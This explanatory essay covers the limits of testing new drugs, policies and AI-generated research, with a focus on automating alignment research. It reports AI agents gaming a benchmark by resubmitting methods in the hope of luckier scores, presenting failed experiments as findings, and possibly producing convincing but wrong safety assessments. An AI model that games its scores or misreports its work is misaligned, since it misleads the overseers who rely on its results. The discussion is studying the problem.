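Neither answer would show what the system does. In Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Aaron Engelhart, a geneticist at the University of Minnesota, called the results interesting but preliminary and said they don't demonstrate gene editing. The claim about a new gene-editing tool therefore needs much more than a promising laboratory result, as does the claim that the lung drug helps patients.

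### Trials that people can stop

Doctors usually test a new drug on a few dozen people, then a few hundred, then a few thousand, and stop if it does too much harm. These stages catch common side effects while few people are at risk, and the later ones show whether the drug works better than a placebo. But a few thousand people may be too few to reveal a harm that affects one patient in 10,000.

They can also miss harms that take longer than the trial to appear. Suppose the lung drug begins to damage some patients' livers after five years, but the trial lasts two. If regulators then approve the drug and 200,000 people start taking it each year, 600,000 will have started by the time the trial's own patients reach the five-year mark. Limiting new patients to 20,000 a year would cut that to 60,000, but would deny many people a drug that might be safe. Researchers can detect the damage sooner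 by continuing to follow the trial's patients. This works less well if the placebo group switches to the drug when the trial ends, because no untreated group is left for comparison.

Resistance is even harder to test for because it depends on how many people take the drug. Suppose one patient in 100,000 carries a strain that can survive the drug and spread. A trial of 1,500 patients has about a 1.5% chance of including such a patient, but a million users would include about ten. If doctors then stopped prescribing the drug, the resistant bacteria would remain, so wide use may be irreversible for other people even though the trial was reversible for each patient.

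A policy's effects can also change with scale. Suppose a town has 1,000 vacancies and 2,000 applicants, and a pilot scheme trains 100 of them. Employers may prefer those 100, so the pilot looks successful even if the trainees only take jobs from other applicants. If the town trains everyone and the number of vacancies stays the same, 1,000 people will still be without work. A pilot covering a few whole towns would reveal this error but might miss effects that spread between towns.

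### Carrying out an AI's research ideas

Advice about what to research also looks different after someone has tried it. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), 43 expert researchers carried out randomly assigned ideas, some written by other experts and some by a language model. Reviewers scored the AI ideas higher as proposals, but that advantage disappeared once they could see experimental results. Scores fell significantly more for the AI ideas than for the human ones. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the average effectiveness score fell from 6.00 to 4.13 for AI ideas and from 4.83 to 4.78 for human ones.

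Carrying out an idea is a useful partial test, but it takes expert time and doesn't measure a research direction's longer-term value. An idea may produce a weak first project and still become important ten years later.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, had AI agents carry out entire research projects. They took the central questions of two unpublished AI papers and gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 six days and $3,000 of model use to answer each one. Because the papers were unpublished, the agents couldn't look up the answers. The researchers who wrote the papers, and had spent months on the same questions, then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

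The researchers rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents had done the engineering without human help, including fixing faulty computing environments and running hundreds of experiments. But they tested promising ideas on small sets of hand-picked or artificial data, gave up on them too soon and presented the failures as findings. One agent tried a few signals, found that none worked and concluded that no working signal existed. Another planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.

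AI reviewers had raised many of the same objections while the agents were working, but the agents mostly added caveats instead of changing their approach. Because both papers were poor, Kirgis and colleagues couldn't tell whether the AI reviewers recognised bad research or would have rejected good research too.

The human reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approaches, but that probably doesn't explain these rejections, since the faults were basic. An expert could still reject a good method because it is unfamiliar, just as a grandmaster rejects AlphaZero's queen retreat. Ordinary blind review isn't clearly better. When NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on whether to accept about a quarter of them.

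Before the experiment, Kirgis and colleagues asked twelve collaborators to predict the outcome. The collaborators' median estimate was a 30% chance that an agent's paper would earn at least a weak acceptance. Nine of eleven expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors, but the agents didn't. Recording these predictions beforehand makes it harder to claim afterwards that the result was obvious. A repeat of one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures. Two research questions are still too few to estimate how often agents would fail, and the team plans to test newer models.

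### Success on a chosen measure

AI agents do much better when they can measure their progress. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of smaller models. These included deception, flattery and complying with disguised harmful requests. For each kind, three to five benchmarks measured the behaviour, and the score on each benchmark was

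(score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before).

A model that improved from 60% to 70% would therefore have closed a quarter of the gap. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which multiplies n scores and takes the nth root. If a method closes half the gap on two benchmarks and none on the third, its overall score is zero, so an agent can't succeed by improving only the easiest one. The researchers also rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

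The researchers used several of the partial tests described above. Each agent had to write down its method before seeing the result, so it couldn't invent a justification afterwards. The researchers also hid one benchmark for each behaviour from the agents. For all ten behaviours, the agents' top-ranked method beat the untrained model on this hidden benchmark. The best methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger and usually reduced the behaviour in Petri, a program that holds simulated conversations to provoke it.

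The agents' best methods outscored proposals from 28 experienced safety researchers. However, those researchers had at most eight hours each and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts. If the scores of 150 equally good methods varied by chance with a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest would be about 8 points above their true level on average. Some agents tried to exploit this chance variation. Of 1,601 methods, 39 were flagged for cheating, 26 of them because an agent had resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score.

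These results are good evidence that the agents reduced the behaviours the benchmarks measure. In the drug example, this is like showing that patients have fewer bacteria in their lungs, which is encouraging but may not mean fewer attacks or longer lives. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their measures only approximate how a model will behave in real use. They also didn't test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks. A new or rare kind of failure may have no benchmark, which would leave the agents without a score to improve.

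In another experiment, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the resulting model scored 65% on Petri's alignment measure, close to the 72% of the version that Anthropic released. This time, though, the agent was trying to raise the Petri score, so the result is weaker evidence than a good score on a test it hadn't seen.

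### Discoveries in unfamiliar concepts

Someone has to decide what all these tests should measure. In *The Legibility Problem* (2026), Matthew Carter, a computational biologist, argues that AI science may outgrow the concepts people would use to make that choice. When scientific revolutions such as quantum mechanics replaced old concepts, people had a generation or more to adjust. AI systems might make such changes in months, especially if they mainly share their findings with each other. Carter fears that people would then be unable to find the useful discoveries among a mass of results that no human institution could interpret or apply.

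One reply is that people can test predictions and products without understanding them. Carter himself mentions metformin, a diabetes drug that people have taken for over 70 years although scientists still don't fully understand how it works, but he answers that it emerged from a long series of human experiments. That history is useful evidence about its safety, but careful trials could supply similar evidence for a drug from an AI system.

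The reply works less well for what a trial can't show. If doctors know that the lung drug also blocks a liver enzyme, they can monitor patients' livers for years. Without knowing how the drug works, they have to guess which delayed harms to look for, and they can't easily judge whether a drug tested on adults will be safe for children. People also can't test a theory that predicts a change in something they can't define or measure.

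People would also have to choose which discoveries to test. If an AI system proposed 10,000 drugs and hospitals could run trials of only 100, a successful trial would justify using a drug but wouldn't help anyone choose which 100 to test. Carter recommends building AI systems that explain discoveries instead of making them, so that people can decide which ones deserve further study. People would need to check those explanations too, since a clear explanation may leave out something important.

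### Which alignment research experiments can settle

Research on making AI safe faces similar difficulties. Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) divides research into three kinds by how people can evaluate it. In "number go up" research, they check whether a score improved, as in the experiments by Chen and colleagues. In normal science, they interpret experiments, make new predictions and check mathematics. In conceptual research, they can only think and argue about whether the work is right.

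Carlsmith classifies research by how people evaluate it rather than by how much thought went into it. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but Carlsmith doesn't count it as conceptual research because other people could test its predictions and check its mathematics.

Much alignment research is normal science by this definition. For example, researchers have trained language models to write insecure code and found that the models also began to behave badly in other ways. Other people can repeat that experiment, vary it and test explanations of the result. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about having AI do this kind of work, because people have a good record of evaluating such work in other sciences. The results from Kirgis and colleagues suggest that the agents they tested still did the work badly, but that experts could tell.

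His examples of conceptual work include identifying ways AI might become dangerous, choosing an overall safety strategy and assembling the evidence that a system is safe to use. People have a much weaker record with this kind of work, as long-running disagreements in philosophy and politics show. Some conceptual work becomes testable later, as AI debate did once language models were good enough to debate. But people may have to rely on a safety argument before they can test it.

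A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *can we safely automate alignment research* objected that normal science also depends on conceptual progress. The commenter had looked up how long certain chemical messengers take to be reabsorbed after release, and had found very different numbers. Choosing between them requires working out what each study actually measured. This is a fair objection to drawing a sharp line between normal science and conceptual research. But further experiments can often help settle a question like this one, and they can't yet do so for many arguments about future AI systems.

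Carlsmith proposes using AI first for experimental research, including research on better ways to evaluate conceptual work. For instance, researchers could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test whether AI assistance helps people find them. They could also keep recent scientific results out of an AI system's training, then test whether non-specialists can use the system to reproduce them. In both tests, researchers would already know the right answers. But they can only plant mistakes they know how to make, and a method that finds those may miss mistakes nobody has thought of.

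Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute are more pessimistic. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that AI systems could produce a convincing but wrong safety assessment even if none of them is trying to deceive anyone. Training rewards research that people approve of, so the mistakes that remain will tend to be ones people don't notice. Some may also be unlike human mistakes. For example, an AI doing safety research might give a test file a name that reveals its purpose to the model being tested, and a human reviewer wouldn't think to check for that.

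Even correct studies can lead to a wrong conclusion if they all rely on the same false assumption, just as several Go programs can share one weakness. Bowkis and colleagues expect this problem to be worse when copies of one AI system do much of the research, because the copies have the same training.

In most sciences, experiments eventually expose such mistakes. Many nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, and they were wrong for decades without causing a disaster. The lung drug is riskier, but doctors can give it to 100 patients first and stop if it harms them. Bowkis and colleagues point out that people can't safely give an advanced AI system the chance to do serious harm and wait to see whether it does.
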